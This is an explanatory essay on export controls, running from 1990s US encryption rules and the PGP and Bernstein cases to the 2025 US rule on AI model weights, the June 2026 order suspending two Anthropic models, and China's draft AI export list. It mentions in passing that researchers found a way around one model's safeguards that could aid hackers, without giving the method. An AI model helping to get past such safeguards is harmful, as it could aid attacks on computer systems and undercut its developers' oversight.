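For most of the Cold War, armies, diplomats and spies were the main users of strong encryption, and the United States listed encryption software as a munition. By the early 1990s, ordinary companies needed strong encryption to protect payments and messages online. The government generally let them export encryption software only if it used short keys, usually 40 bits.

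An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key, which Netscape offered in the American version of its browser, has 2^88 times as many. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers.

The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, because printed matter was exempt. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of PGP by scanning thousands of pages from books exported legally from the United States.

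The State Department had already made the same distinction between paper and disks. In 1994, it ruled that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported but that a disk containing source code printed in the book could not, even though anyone with the book could type in the code by hand.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it. He argued that source code is speech and that the export licensing system let officials censor it in advance. A district judge agreed, and a federal appeals panel upheld the ruling 2-1 in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules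 were valid, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

President Clinton moved most encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules at the end of 1996. In January 2000, the department let companies export most products with keys of any length after a review, and exporters of publicly available source code had to do little more than notify the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change, complaining that they were losing customers to foreign competitors.

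The controls partly worked. A determined foreign user could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and for years that was weak. Intelligence agencies presumably benefited. The controls continued to weaken security long after they ended, because programs kept the old export settings for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using those settings.

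Model weights are harder to export in a printed book than encryption source code. Printed as hexadecimal digits at 3,000 characters a page, a 1-terabyte model would fill about 670 million pages. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights, since people don't write or read them as they do source code. An unpublished training technique is much closer to the encryption case, because it can fit in an ordinary research paper.

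### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide chip-licensing system that also put model weights on the control list for the first time. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code.

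Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a group of approved countries. Companies based in those countries could receive the weights under an exception. The rule also exempted their permanent staff from the deemed-export requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended the control to weights produced anywhere in the world with chips under American export control, so developers could not avoid the licence requirement by training abroad.

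Open-weight models were exempt if their licence terms were loose enough for the weights to count as published. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than the largest open-weight model. A company could train an open-weight model further without the result becoming controlled, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher.

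These exemptions make sense, because controlling a file achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equivalent. But they also let foreign developers weaken the control. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have come off the list.

None of this took practical effect. BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the criteria, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were then unsure for a year and a half which parts of it still applied. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that extended the chip controls to remote access.

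Weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the American control list. A developer could probably sell its weights to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a licence, unless the buyer or its intended use was restricted or the government had specifically told the developer to apply for one.

### Testing the 10^26 threshold

The time needed to reach the threshold depends on the number and speed of the chips:

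training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 might sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. A developer with 25,000 of them would need 10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations. In early 2025, it seemed reasonable to expect that the next generation of leading models would be trained on about this scale.

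It turned out to be a poor one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute. In many cases the company had used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also reports a later clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run.

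If the rule had been in force, it would not have covered most of Anthropic's models that year. It might still have covered the most important ones, since a commenter on the same post notes that the disclosure is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. BIS would still have depended on developers to report their own totals, because outside estimates were evidently unreliable.

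A fixed compute threshold covers less as algorithms improve. At the 2012–2023 rate of progress in language models, a result that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 by December 2026. To keep covering models of the same ability, BIS would have had to cut the threshold to about a seventh of its original level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures.

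Lowering the compute threshold for export controls would bring many more models under them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 training operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. If export controls used that threshold, a licensing office would spend much of its time on models far less capable than the leading ones.

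According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the initial training run accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and regulators may not count all the compute these methods use.

A measure that tracks a model's ability more closely would help, but the obvious candidates also have gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

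### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US government took a different approach and named the models it wanted to control. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The requirement covered access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

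The government acted after researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards that could help hackers, which the administration considered a grave danger. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told members of Congress that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

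On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

Export controls are legally difficult to apply to remote model access because customers send questions and receive answers, never the weights. BIS had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, access to a model may not be a "release" at all. The law applies more easily to individual answers, since an answer that explains how to break into a computer might itself be controlled technology. But the letter covered the models as a whole, including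 their answers to harmless questions.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the argument for the government. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if officials think a model could give foreign hackers dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the details later. That is a fair reason to suspend access for a few days, but a less convincing one for requiring licences for users in every country, since the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

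The order also kept the models from people who could have used them for defence. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, AI policy researcher Helen Toner says export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because allies were supposed to be using the models to protect their own networks. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

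Enforcement would have been difficult if Anthropic had tried to keep American customers online. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that inspectors can check a controlled machine's serial number and visit the building where it is kept, but a cloud model gives them nothing to inspect. Users can disguise their location, and an American can forward a model's answers to anyone.

### China's draft list

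China's commerce ministry published its proposal on 16 October 2026 as part of a wider revision of the country's technology export catalogue. The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other entries cover computing clusters and the design of AI chips with stacked components. The entries on models and agents focus on data and purpose, whereas the American rule used a computing threshold. Even a small model could therefore be completely banned from export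 if it was trained on sensitive records.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even if the underlying technology was restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad. The Anthropic order did almost the reverse, restricting access to models whose weights stayed on the company's servers. China's approach would let companies earn money abroad without handing over their technology, but it would not stop a foreign competitor from distilling their models. The exemption may not last, since Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

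Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt. New open-source exports would still need a licence, though under a simplified procedure. The American rule of 2025 left developers free to publish their weights, whereas China's draft would require a licence first. This requirement matters more in China because many of its leading developers publish their weights.

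Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the list was final. The public could comment until 15 November. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with state television. Their registrations covered open releases and licensing for overseas use. Six days is quick for an approval of this kind, which suggests that Beijing mainly wants to know what is leaving the country, at least for now.

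The catalogue covers technology, but Chinese officials have also tried to limit what experts might reveal in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information. This advice is much milder than Britain's old ban on the emigration of artisans, but it reflects the same worry that experts will share valuable knowledge abroad.

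### What a licence adds to a company's own security

All these controls depend on people willing to apply for a licence. Anthropic switched off two models within hours, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, because each had a business that its government could damage. An intelligence agency that steals weights will not apply for a licence, and neither will an engineer who secretly uploads his employer's files. Controls also do little to stop an owner who wants the information to spread, as Zimmermann did, especially if publication is exempt.

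Besides losing technology to theft, companies transfer it to rivals deliberately, through sales, joint ventures, foreign offices and recruitment. A company with legitimate business to lose has good reason to fear violating export controls. Toshiba was so worried that it tried to buy back the evidence of its chip deal with East Germany, and the episode probably made the company and its competitors more careful about later sales.

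Licensing also makes some prosecutions easier. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the information, as they do in trade secret cases. Wilful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret, and the government can impose civil fines even for unintended violations. The 2025 rule would have used the threat of these penalties to make cloud companies ask whether a foreign customer training a very large model planned to export it.

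A licence can also require better security. Under the 2025 rule, a company from an approved country that wanted to keep controlled weights elsewhere had to store them in a facility that met some of the government's security standards. A future rule could require protection at RAND's SL3 or SL4 before weights go abroad. But export law would not cover copies in American data centres unless someone exported them or a foreign person gained access. Protecting those copies would be left to the developer or to a separate security law.
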